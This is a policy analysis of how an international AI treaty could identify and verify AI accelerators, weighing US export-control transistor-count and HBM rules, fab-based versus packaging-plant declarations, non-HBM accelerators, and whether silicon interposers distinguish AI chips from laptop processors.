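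| An accelerator package 100 mm square with six HBM4 stacks | 12,288 | 10,000 | 1.2 | no |

The choice of area matters much more than the exact threshold, because the gap between HBM and ordinary memory is so wide. When a stack is inside a package, the rule uses the package's area, so in a large enough package the density falls below the threshold and the memory no longer qualifies. The last row is not a problem in American law, because the HBM entry excludes packages that combine HBM with logic and mainly do processing, which other entries cover according to their performance. But if a treaty used the same formula to decide whether an accelerator contains HBM, large accelerators would wrongly fail the test. The treaty should use the area of the stack itself, wherever the stack is.

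Bandwidth is also a performance figure that an outsider can't see, the same weakness the bureau complained of in logic chips. The January 2025 rule offers a physical alternative. Its definition of an advanced memory chip includes any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

The presence of HBM is almost enough to identify an AI chip. The bureau says that almost all advanced chips for AI data centers have it, but that it sometimes goes into harmless consumer electronics. In the same December 2024 rule, the bureau also went beyond contents by controlling machines for etching through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, a proportion it believes separates advanced packaging from older processes.

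### The industry's objections

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, sent the bureau comments on the January rule. It objected to how much work the rule created for chips that nobody would use for AI, but it didn't dispute counting transistors in the finished package.

The association asked the bureau to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. This exemption would be sensible for finished packages, but for bare dies it would recreate the gap the rule was meant to close, because an OSAT could combine ten dies of nine billion transistors each into a package with 90 billion. The association's fallback proposal partly addresses this by limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection.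 A small die with no fast link to its neighbors is much less useful as a building block for an accelerator.

Prototypes are a harder case. Fabs often print several customers' test designs on the same wafers to share the cost, and each customer gets a few hundred dies. The association wanted the bureau to exempt these wafers, or at least to accept the fab's word that a die has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It argued that the count can't change once the fab has cut the wafer. That is true of the die, but an OSAT can still put several dies in one package. The association also offered a cap of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user. The two figures are roughly consistent. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 82 full exposures, so ten wafers hold at most about 820 copies of a design that is printed once per exposure.

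If each of the 600 dies became an accelerator as powerful as an H100, they would fill 37 clusters of 16, the largest size that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. A customer could also place an order in every production run. A treaty could include such an exemption only with a yearly limit per customer, probably below 600 dies. The association's request to exempt a fab's own test chips is easier to grant, because the OSAT sends them back to the fab, where someone can count them.

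The association also wanted the bureau to leave dummy transistors out of the count. These do no computing, and designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. They make no difference under the density-times-area method, which doesn't depend on what is on the die. They matter only when a company uses the design file for a close case. The rule then requires it to count "both active and passive" transistors, but doesn't specify whether that includes dummies. For a treaty, it would be safer to include them and raise the limit slightly, because an inspector can measure a die's area but would have to trust the designer about which transistors are dummies.

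The association's best point was that an OSAT sometimes has to attest to a package before building it. If a customer is neither approved nor authorized, the fab needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers, so the OSAT can describe only what it plans to build. It might change those plans in good faith, or it could deliberately promise a small package and build a large one.

The bureau's own HBM rule suggests a solution. It exempts some slower HBM, with a density below 3.3, so a supplier can send stacks to a packaging plant in China under certain conditions. Unless the plant has an American or allied owner, it must return the finished packages to the supplier, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the supplier must resolve the discrepancy before shipping the packages to their designer, or report it to the bureau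 within 60 days. A logic rule could likewise require a stated plan for the package before the fab ships the dies and a count afterward.

A commenter made a related request that the bureau stop approving companies that only test chips, because only the company that assembles a package can confirm how many transistors it contains. This supports declaring by contents more generally, since the packaging plant is the first place where anyone can check the whole product.

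The bureau forecast 375 extra license applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That time estimate seems low, because a fab's quarterly report has to include a 21-question form on each authorized designer, with questions such as whether the designer lacks a website or is paying more than the market price.

### The rule in December 2026

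The rule is still in force, with changes to which designers' declarations are accepted. Under the original text, designers from cooperating countries counted as authorized until April 13, 2026. After that, they would have to apply for approval and would keep the status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026.

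A larger change took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in places that need a license for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Those places now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and which ways they lose depends on where they or their parent companies are headquartered. The bureau's own summary describes the reduction and mentions no new transistor limits. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could change again.

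The Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* ("US closes 'fast track' for AI chips routed through Southeast Asia"; 이, 2026) reported that Washington had sharply cut back the approved-OSAT route to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It also reported concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean OSATs. If that account is right, the bureau no longer considers a trusted packager's count sufficient when it doesn't know who is behind the order.

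There is little public evidence about enforcement. An undated Tom's Hardware headline, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, reports that a House member called for the government to enforce a Biden-era control on chipmakers' due diligence, apparently this one. The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 regulation, which the bureau says it never enforced. The two January rules are easy to confuse because they came out within days of each other, but rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule doesn't remove the presumption for fabs and OSATs.

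The rule has therefore shown that a government can write a contents test and that companies can apply it, but not yet that the test catches cheaters.

### What a treaty between rivals could keep

The American rule depends on trusted companies, and a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't join either approved list. The bureau excludes these companies because they might face pressure to give fabs false information. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side could raise the same objection to the other's companies, since any government that wanted to hide accelerators could pressure its own packaging plants. An attestation from one of those plants would then be no more reliable than the government's own declaration.

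Large processors for laptops and servers can also exceed 30 billion transistors. This is a minor nuisance in the American system, because Apple or AMD can clear such a chip with a datasheet. A treaty without approved designers would rely on the 30-billion line alone to separate these chips from AI accelerators, which the bureau never intended, so a plant that packaged such laptop processors would have to declare itself. Negotiators could raise the line, or they could require both a high count and HBM, as Red Flag 19 did. Requiring both would exclude most consumer products but miss any accelerator that used a different kind of memory. A second, higher limit for packages without HBM would catch the largest of those accelerators, and the American rule uses that structure from 2027.

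The method of counting transistors carries over to an agreement between states better than the system of trust does. Inspectors could multiply a die's area by its transistor density without seeing the design file, so a state could allow the count without revealing how its chips work. However, the density figure comes from the fab, and a state might understate it. A 300 mm² die counts as 33 billion transistors at 110 million per square millimeter but as only 27 billion at 90 million. The parties would need to agree on a table of densities for each process, or have the right to examine sample dies.

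Comparing the number of HBM stacks before and after packaging could also work between rivals if different parties supplied the two numbers. But a 1 percent tolerance may be too tight, because TSMC's reported packaging yield is just above 98 percent. A plant could exceed the tolerance by throwing away failed packages, so it would have to keep them for counting. The tolerance may also be too loose, because 1 percent of a million stacks is 10,000, enough for more than 1,600 accelerators with six stacks each.

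Under a licensing rule, officials can judge each shipment separately, but a declaration has to name plants, and a plant's products can change from month to month. The treaty would need to specify whether a plant becomes declarable when it accepts an order for accelerators, when it ships the first one, or as soon as it could make one. Using the order is probably best, because orders come before production and leave records at two companies. This would still leave out idle lines that could package accelerators but have no orders for them yet, which a declaration by process would cover.

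Access would also have to change. OSATs that apply for approval must agree to on-site reviews by American officials, so the rule already provides for government inspections of packaging plants. Rival countries would need the right to inspect each other's plants. The bureau, though, gets its regular reports from the fabs rather than the packagers. It reasoned that only a few fabs can make these chips, and that they are in the best position to help check the much larger number of designers and OSATs they work with.

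## The case for relying on chip and memory fabs instead

The American rule gets its regular reports from fabs, and a treaty could go further by basing the whole declaration on fabs. States would declare the plants that make advanced processor dies or HBM, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would use packaging plants only to check the fabs' figures.

The main argument for this view is that every accelerator needs a processor die from a fab, even if the company replaces CoWoS with EMIB or leaves out HBM altogether. A list of fabs would therefore remain useful after changes in packaging that would make a list of packaging lines obsolete.

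### Why start at the fab

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training, put the number of facilities able to make chips at 14 nm or below at fewer than two dozen worldwide. Scher and colleagues point out that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably ran at only two or three plants. The list of plants needs updating as chip designs change, since SemiAnalysis reports that all the leading accelerators are moving to 3 nm-class processes in 2026.

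Fabs are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. They expect fabs to become easier to hide if an agreement has to cover less powerful chips. A new packaging line gives less warning, because its equipment can arrive within months, while a leading-edge fab takes years to build.

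Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors could watch a fab by monitoring everything that leaves the site and checking the fab's purchases for undeclared materials or machines. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, is a precedent. It let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to hold a missile when it left a former missile plant. Wafers are much easier to carry than missiles. A standard carrier holds 25, and each wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so one box could supply about 1,500 accelerators. Inspectors would have to account for each box, which is more intrusive than checking trucks.

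Falsifying a fab's output would at least take many accomplices. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that a change to a chip's mask, the pattern a fab prints, normally passes through several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Many employees would therefore know of the change, and one of them might tell an inspector.

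Lithography machines are a weaker basis for monitoring than the fabs themselves. Tracking ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the usual proposal, would miss some relevant chips. Groq, an American startup, made its first AI chip on a 14 nm process, which doesn't need EUV, and Chinese fabs have made 7 nm-class chips with older machines. Scher and colleagues' definition of advanced chips, which includes anything made at 28 nm or finer, would cover these cases, along with a great many ordinary chips.

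### Packaging in the verification proposals

Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication and continue it through packaging. They would also have states control transfers of certain equipment, including advanced-packaging machines. Their draft therefore supports putting fabs first, but not leaving packaging out.

Other proposals focus less on packaging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests tracking EUV machines to identify all the relevant fabs, and doesn't single out packaging. Baker, Kulp and colleagues want inspectors to verify the location and owner of randomly sampled AI chips "from manufacturing to end-of-life destruction", also without a separate step for packaging. The manufacturing controls in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cover fabs, their equipment and their materials.

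This is weak evidence that packaging doesn't matter. Harack and colleagues say they leave the details of the supply chain to other work because it is already heavily studied, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues focus mostly on how data centers use their chips. None of them compares declaring fabs with declaring packaging lines and finds the second unnecessary.

A chain of custody would still have to include packaging, because that step turns the wafers a fab ships into the packaged chips a data center receives. To connect the fab's records with the data center's, inspectors need to know how many dies the packager cut from each wafer, how many it threw away and how many went into each package. If they can't check those numbers, a packager could report good dies as scrap and sell them.

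### Recognizing a finished AI chip

Scher and colleagues expect production monitoring to have little effect on other industries, because they consider AI chips "easily differentiated" from phone chips by their HBM and matrix hardware.

They are right about a finished phone chip and a finished H100. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while phones use ordinary low-power memory. Phone processors also have circuits for running small AI models, so the matrix hardware differs only in degree. These circuits are usually called NPUs, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes them. Apple rated the NPU in its A17 Pro phone chip at 35 trillion operations per second. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) is 280, compared with 15,824 for the H100. An inspector who could test both chips could easily tell them apart.

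Inspectors would find it harder to tell AI chips from other chips by looking at the circuits. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector would therefore have to rely on a performance test or on visible features such as HBM, and a bare processor wafer has no HBM yet.

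Many products also fall between a phone chip and an H100. Scher and colleagues write in their notes on definitions that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They instead measure the total computing capacity of a cluster, and require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents whatever the chips are called. This works for data centers, but a factory makes individual chips, and nearly every chip is far below the limit on its own. Neither the cluster limit nor the features of a finished chip can determine which plants to declare, so that decision is left to the unwritten annex.

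### Accelerators that don't need an interposer

The best evidence for relying on fabs is that a declaration of CoWoS or EMIB lines would miss some accelerators. These accelerators avoid HBM by either keeping their working memory on the processor die or using cheaper memory chips on the circuit board.

Groq's design is the clearest example of on-die memory. To produce each word, or part of a word, a language model has to read a large share of its stored parameters, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. Groq puts the parameters in SRAM, the fast memory that ordinary processors use for short-term storage. According to SemiAnalysis, one selling point of Groq's first chip was that it could be made and packaged entirely in the United States, while competitors relied on Taiwan for logic and packaging and on South Korea for HBM.

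The design is now part of Nvidia's main product line. SamMobile (2026) reports that Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion in December 2025 for a non-exclusive license and most of its key engineers. The resulting chip, the LP30, was in full-scale production by August 2026 on a 4 nm process at Samsung's Pyeongtaek campus in South Korea. According to Nvidia, it has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second. 3DTested (2026) puts the bandwidth of the HBM on Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 22 terabytes a second.

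The LP30 is fast but has little memory. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM, as much memory as 1.6 H100s, and storing a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 2,000 chips. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) argues that this limit made large installations of the earlier Groq chip impractical without a specific customer in mind. To work around this, Nvidia has Rubin GPUs and LP30 chips jointly compute every layer of a model, so the usual installation also includes accelerators with HBM.

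Cerebras, another American company, puts even more memory on the silicon by not cutting the wafer into separate dies. Its WSE-3 is a single square chip with 44 GB of SRAM and an area of 46,225 mm², 54 times the reticle limit. TSMC prints wiring across the gaps where a saw would normally separate the dies. (TSMC's wafer-scale fan-out is a different method, which joins separate dies.) An inspector at the fab could count these accelerators by counting wafers, but would never see one on a CoWoS line.

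Other designs use GDDR, the memory on gaming cards, or LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. Both have far fewer connections than HBM, so ordinary circuit-board wiring is enough, but they are also slower. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card gets 1,792 gigabytes a second from 16 GDDR7 chips, slightly less than one HBM4 stack delivers. The lower speed matters less when a model is reading a prompt than when it is writing an answer, because it can process many words of the prompt each time it reads its parameters.

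Nvidia announced Rubin CPX for this purpose in September 2025, with a single large die and 128 GB of GDDR7. It may never reach the market in that form. 3DTested reports that Groq's chip displaced one of Nvidia's own from the roadmap. The displaced chip is most likely Rubin CPX, which was also meant to assist the main Rubin GPU. Qualcomm and Intel announced LPDDR accelerators in October 2025. LPDDR removes the need for an interposer between processor and memory, but a designer might still use advanced packaging to join several processor dies.

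| Product | Memory | Main AI use | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 (LP30) | 500 MB of SRAM on the die | Writing answers | In full-scale production |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM on the wafer | Training and running models | On sale since 2024 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 128 GB of GDDR7 | Reading prompts | Probably displaced by Groq 3 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB of LPDDR per card | Running models | Launch planned for 2026 |
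| Intel Crescent Island | 160 GB of LPDDR5X | Running models | Samples planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 GB of GDDR6X | Running models, small training jobs | Older gaming card, still in use |

Gaming cards are the most awkward case, because companies and researchers can buy them as consumer products and then put them in servers. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. Forty-eight of them would slightly exceed the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis. Harack and colleagues think most consumer GPUs are of little use for large-scale AI, but that some high-end models may need controls. They also warn that including consumer GPUs would bring in a "staggering number of chips".

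### How much computing power this is

No public dataset counts these products as a group, so any figure for their share is a rough estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million accelerators. If the average accelerator in that total is about as powerful as an H100, 5 percent of the total is equivalent to about a million H100s. The table shows how many units of each product would match that.

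| Product | Assumed power of one unit | Units needed for 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| LP30 | 1 H100, probably too generous | 1 million chips, or about 3,900 racks |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 126 H100s, from its advertised 125 petaflops | 8,000 |
| RTX 4090 | one third of an H100 | 3 million |

Nvidia is unlikely to have installed 3,900 racks within months of reaching full production. Crescent Island was due only as samples, and the AI200 is in its first year at best. The purpose-built designs therefore probably supply less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. That share could grow quickly, particularly for Cerebras, because 8,000 wafers is a small order for TSMC. Its CoWoS lines handle many times that number every month. Gaming cards are harder to estimate, since sales figures don't show how many end up in servers. A million RTX 4090s in servers would add 1 to 2 percent.

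Most of this hardware is better at running models than at training them. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. Training a trillion-parameter model this way would fill the memory of about 200 H100s or 32,000 LP30 chips. ServeTheHome (2026) describes Groq's chips as handling a step where Nvidia's GPUs are weak, generating a model's output. Cerebras is the main exception, since it also sells its systems for training and can keep a model's parameters in separate memory units. Gaming cards can train small models, but their limited memory and slow connections make them poorly suited to large ones.

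Failing to detect a few percent of chips that mainly run models would do limited damage to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. It would matter more under an agreement that also limited how widely companies could deploy AI. Even under a training limit, hidden chips of this kind could be useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because much of the computing goes into running the model to generate those attempts.

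### What the fab can't see

The main objection to the fabs-first view is that the same fabs also make processors for phones and computers. In 2025, four large companies' accelerators used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, so an inspector at the fab would have had to sort through roughly nine wafers of other products for each relevant one. AI's growing share of 3 nm wafers should reduce this problem at the newest fabs, but not at older ones.

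Die size would help a fab identify accelerators, because many use dies close to the reticle limit and phone processors are much smaller. But AMD's MI300X divides its computing among eight dies of about 115 mm² each, not much bigger than a phone processor. The fab knows it is making a separate design for AMD, but it has to rely on AMD to say what the design does. Once a packager has put the eight dies together with eight stacks of HBM, the product's purpose is obvious.

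Sales records from HBM fabs alone can't show how many AI accelerators were made either. They show how many stacks the fabs sold, but some stacks go into network equipment and other specialized processors, and different accelerators use different numbers of stacks. Even if inspectors also counted deliveries, they would need the packager's records to work out how many accelerators were built with those stacks.

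The packaging plant has no such advantage with Groq's chip, which has no HBM and can go into an ordinary flip-chip package. The HBM test that Scher and colleagues suggest would also miss it. Chips like this are the strongest reason to start at the fab, but they are also the hardest to recognize there because they lack the usual sign, HBM.

The fab could still recognize an LP30 die by its transistor count. Its 500 MB of SRAM is 4 billion bits, and a standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so the memory alone has about 24 billion transistors. The computing circuits would need only about 6 billion more for the die to reach the 30-billion threshold in the American rule. A fab could make that estimate before shipping any wafers. However, the threshold would also cover large laptop and server processors.

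## Do silicon interposers mark AI accelerators?

Nvidia's main data-center GPUs from 2016 to 2022 all sat on silicon interposers, and Patel described TSMC's version, CoWoS-S, as by far the highest-volume form of 2.5D packaging. In 2026, however, a treaty that made states declare every line that places dies on a silicon interposer would cover lines for Intel laptop processors, which are mounted on a piece of silicon that fits the description. It would also miss lines for Nvidia's newest GPUs, which no longer use a silicon interposer.

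### How TSMC builds a CoWoS-S package

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is roughly the order of assembly.

1. TSMC etches narrow holes partway into a blank silicon wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These become the through-silicon vias.
2. It builds layers of wiring on top by cutting trenches into glass, filling them with copper and polishing away the excess. It can also etch capacitors into the silicon to steady the power supply.
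3. One exposure can't cover a large interposer, so the lithography machine prints neighboring areas with different masks and joins the wiring at the boundaries.
4. TSMC takes processors and HBM stacks that have passed their tests and attaches them face down with micro-bumps.
5. Resin fills the gaps under the dies, and molding compound fills the spaces between them.
6. TSMC grinds the back of the wafer until the copper vias show, then forms larger solder bumps there.
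7. A saw cuts the wafer into modules. TSMC solders each module to a package substrate and adds a lid or a stiffening ring.

*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by the TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives a spacing of 30 to 60 µm for the micro-bumps in the fourth step. It lists 0.8 µm lines with 0.8 µm gaps as the finest wiring in the small silicon bridges of CoWoS-L, which TSMC matches to the wiring in CoWoS-S. With lines and gaps of that size, the 2,048 data lines of an HBM4 stack fit into a strip 3.3 mm wide, compared with 8 mm on an organic interposer.

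### Why 3.3 reticles is the limit

TSMC's 3.3-reticle limit for CoWoS-S is only about 2,700 mm² because its engineers count a reticle as roughly 830 mm², not 858 mm². A treaty should state areas in square millimeters to avoid this ambiguity.

Stitching is one reason for the limit. Hu and colleagues report that TSMC needed four masks to make a silicon interposer of about 2,500 mm². With more masks, the machine spends more time on each wafer and has to line up submicron wires across more boundaries.

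Defects also become more costly as the area grows. Suppose 95 percent of one-reticle pieces have no fatal defect. If defects fall at random, about 84 percent of 3.3-reticle interposers and 75 percent of 5.5-reticle ones would be sound. TSMC's real yields are much better, but they follow the same pattern. Fewer large interposers also fit on a wafer, so each defective one wastes a larger share of it.

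Heat causes the mechanical problems. Silicon expands by roughly 3 parts per million per degree and an organic substrate by around 15. The CoWoS-L interposer that Hu and colleagues tested measured 43 by 58 mm, and a silicon interposer of that size would have corners 36 mm from its center. If nothing held the silicon and substrate together, a corner of the substrate would shrink nearly 0.09 mm further than the silicon above it as the solder cooled by about 200 degrees, which is more than half the distance between neighboring solder bumps. The bumps do hold them together, so the package bends, and the stress can crack a joint or the silicon. Large packages are also fragile in use. Patel says that server makers cracked dies on Nvidia's V100 by overtightening the screws on its cooler, and that Nvidia put a lid over the A100 as a result.

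Hou, Lee and colleagues estimated in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* that an interposer of five to six reticles would be 75 to 85 mm long, and that soldering it to the substrate would become the bottleneck. They thought a silicon interposer could still work at four reticles, but Hu and colleagues considered that size extremely challenging. TSMC now directs customers who need more than 3.3 reticles to CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R, which replace the single piece of silicon with small bridges or polymer wiring.

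This limit matters for a definition because designers make accelerators more powerful partly by putting more silicon and memory in each package. The largest accelerators are therefore the least likely to have a silicon interposer.

### Programmable chips, gaming cards and supercomputers

Silicon interposers went into production before HBM reached the market. The first customer product in TSMC's chronology is the Xilinx 7V2000T of 2012. It is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. Xilinx wanted an FPGA too large to make economically as one die, so it divided the design into slices and placed them side by side on an interposer.

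AMD brought the method to consumers in 2015 with the Radeon R9 Fury X, a gaming card. Its Fiji GPU shared an interposer of about 1,000 mm² with four HBM stacks. UMC, rather than TSMC, made the interposer. AMD's later Vega gaming cards also combined HBM with an interposer.

Nvidia's P100 followed in 2016 and its V100 in 2017, both for data centers. But they shared TSMC's lines with different kinds of products, including a HiSilicon processor, networking chips from MediaTek, NEC's Aurora vector processor and Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Of the nine customer entries that TSMC dates from 2012 to 2018, only three are plainly data-center GPUs or AI accelerators. TSMC's list is publicity and gives no volumes, so it shows the range of uses but not their shares. In *Behind CoWoS (part 2)* (Ho, 2026), former TSMC executive Shin-Puu Jeng discusses how the company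 turned this niche laboratory concept into an industry standard. The close association with AI is fairly recent. By 2025, four companies' accelerators used about 87 percent of all CoWoS capacity.

No packaging rule can distinguish two products that use the same packaged chip. One 2019 entry in TSMC's list is an unnamed 7 nm GPU with four HBM stacks, one terabyte a second of bandwidth and a one-reticle interposer. The description fits AMD's Vega 20, which AMD sold both as a data-center accelerator and in the Radeon VII gaming card. If that is the chip, an inspector on the packaging line could not have told the two products apart. Gaming cards have since gone back to GDDR memory and are unlikely to return to HBM soon, because it is scarce and expensive.

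### Switch chips in 2026

Nvidia uses CoWoS-S for its Quantum and Spectrum switch chips, according to Wallstreetcn. These chips route data between the GPUs in a data center. They are part of the same data center expansion as accelerators but don't run AI models. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Teams up with TSMC for Silicon Photonics Switches, Expected in 2025-26* (2025) describes newer versions with optical components inside the package. TSMC has learned to combine these components with CoWoS.

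Nobody has published a wafer count for these switches. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 780,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2026 combines switches, GPUs and server processors. If switches used only 1 percent, that would be 7,800 wafers, or about 125,000 packages at the largest CoWoS-S size and more at smaller sizes. Broadcom's 300,000 wafers are just as hard to divide, because they include Google's TPUs as well as switch chips. Wallstreetcn calls high-end switch chips Broadcom's main product and reports that the company's Tomahawk series is moving entirely to CoWoS, but doesn't specify the version.

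Only Xilinx and Cisco are clearly outside the accelerator business, and together they account for about 1 percent of the estimated demand.

Switch chips would barely change a list of plants, because TSMC's CoWoS sites would already be on it for their accelerators. The switches would mostly add work for inspectors who had to separate them from accelerators in each plant's records.

Server processors are a bigger category, but a rule limited to silicon interposers would probably exclude most of them. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC gives accelerators priority on its fully booked CoWoS lines, so orders for server processors are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Wallstreetcn expects those companies to focus on the equivalents of CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R.

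### Intel's laptop processors

Foveros is Intel's name for a group of methods that place several dies, which Intel calls tiles, on a shared base. Intel's *Foveros 2.5D packaging technology enables complex chip designs* (2025) says that a passive base die with through-silicon vias is "also known as a silicon interposer". If a rule used the term "silicon interposer", this brochure would be evidence that Intel's laptop chips belong on the list.

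Independent teardowns match the brochure. TechInsights' *Intel Core Meteor Lake Chiplet Package Advanced Packaging Essentials* found four active tiles on a passive interposer in Meteor Lake, the laptop family Intel launched at the end of 2023. TechInsights' *Intel Core Ultra X7 358H Microprocessor* describes three tiles on a passive silicon interposer in a newer laptop chip from the Panther Lake family. Intel extended the method to desktop computers with Arrow Lake in October 2024, according to heise online's *Core Ultra 200S*.

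Intel's own count, reported in PC Gamer's *Intel says it has shipped nearly 100 million AI PC processors*, is nearly 100 million AI PC processors (those that include an NPU) from Meteor Lake to the end of 2025. The figure isn't broken down by packaging method, but the main processor families it covers all use Foveros. That is close to 50 million a year, in a PC market that Futurum's *Intel Q4 FY 2025* puts at more than 290 million units in 2025. The two-year total would be about five times the estimated 20.2 million AI accelerators worldwide.

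Fewer laptop processors may use silicon interposers as Intel cuts costs on its cheaper models. In August 2026 Intel explained how it had made Wildcat Lake, a processor for budget machines, cheaper. *Intel Details Wildcat Lake Cost Savings With 38% Smaller Compute Die* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Intel replaced Foveros with an ordinary organic package and widened the bump spacing from 36 to 110 µm. The area for the connection between the dies grew by 70 percent. Panther Lake, in the more expensive half of Intel's laptop range, still uses the interposer, so an interposer alone would still not distinguish AI accelerators from laptop processors.

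### What separates a laptop chip from an accelerator

Bump spacing doesn't distinguish AI accelerators from laptop processors. Foveros bumps are 36 µm apart, toward the fine end of TSMC's 30 to 60 µm range for CoWoS. A maximum of 40 µm would include the laptop processors that use Foveros and exclude some accelerators.

The number of wires doesn't distinguish AI accelerators from laptop chips either. *Meteor Lake and Arrow Lake Intel Next-Gen 3D Client Architecture Platform* (Gomes, Morgan and colleagues) lists about 2,000 connections between Meteor Lake's processor tile and its neighbor, almost the same number as on an HBM4 stack. Meteor Lake's connections each run at a quarter of the speed of HBM4's, so the laptop link carries roughly 500 gigabytes a second. The capacitors are also similar. Intel's base die provides 500 nanofarads per square millimeter, and Hou and colleagues give 320 for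 an earlier generation of CoWoS-S.

A rule covering only passive interposers, meaning those without working transistors, would still catch laptops with Intel's Meteor Lake and Panther Lake processors, which use Foveros packaging with a passive base. Earlier sources had pointed to active bases. In 2022 Patel wrote that both layers of a Foveros product contain active elements, and Intel's slides from the same period show a base tile that could hold memory and logic. An accelerator designer could also escape the rule by adding a few transistors to the interposer.

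Size and memory do separate AI accelerators from desktop chips that use silicon interposers. TechPowerUp cites an estimate of 300.9 mm² for the base tile of a desktop Arrow Lake chip. The estimate is plausible because the four active tiles total about 250 mm², based on areas from heise online and Tom's Hardware's *Arrow Lake die shot shows off the details of Intel's chiplet-based design*, and two blank filler pieces take up more of the space. The largest CoWoS-S interposer is nine times as big as that base tile.

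| | Accelerator on CoWoS-S | Intel processor on Foveros |
|---|---|---|
| Bump spacing | 30 to 60 µm | 36 µm |
| Area of the silicon base | up to about 2,700 mm² | about 300 mm² (Arrow Lake desktop) |
| Bases per 300 mm wafer, on a grid | 16 at the largest size | about 190 |
| Memory | HBM on the interposer | ordinary DRAM, off the interposer |

The difference in area can mislead an inspector who counts only wafers. Fifty million processors a year, at 190 base tiles to a wafer, would use about 263,000 wafers. An inspector who assumed that each wafer held 16 accelerators would wrongly report 4.2 million accelerators.

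A condition about memory should specify HBM, because one that covered any memory packaged with a processor would also catch Lunar Lake, another laptop family. Most of these processors use memory modules or chips on the circuit board, but Lunar Lake has its memory inside the package. TechInsights' *Intel Lunar Lake 16th Gen TSMC N3 I/O Tile Digital Floorplan* describes a Foveros assembly with two ordinary memory packages beside it. They deliver about 137 gigabytes a second, a fifteenth of what one HBM4 stack delivers.

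### Interposers from other makers

Samsung's I-Cube is similar to CoWoS-S. In 2022 its only major customer was the Chinese company Baidu, which used it for AI accelerators. UMC's work for AMD shows that a company that doesn't make leading-edge processors can also supply the interposer, while another company assembles the package. Negotiators would have to decide whether the interposer plant or the assembly plant must be declared. The assembly plant is the better choice, because it is the only one where an inspector can see what sits on the interposer.

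Intel's brand names, like TSMC's, are not a reliable guide to whether a package has a silicon interposer. Foveros-S, the version in Panther Lake, has one, but Foveros-R replaces it with redistribution layers and Foveros-B uses silicon bridges.

### Adding HBM or a minimum area

Requiring HBM as well as a silicon interposer would exclude all of Intel's laptop and desktop processors. It would also exclude FPGAs without HBM and most switch chips, which keep their data in on-die memory. Some products would still qualify, including supercomputer processors like the A64FX and network chips that use HBM to hold data waiting for transmission. Even if every Xilinx and Cisco wafer carried HBM, the two companies would add only about 1 percent to the 2026 total. Broadcom's share is the main uncertainty.

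A minimum interposer area would exclude laptop chips just as well. A threshold of 600 mm² would be twice the size of Arrow Lake's base tile and would still include the one-reticle GPU of 2019. An inspector could measure the area with a ruler. But the threshold would also include large FPGAs and switch chips, whether or not they had HBM.

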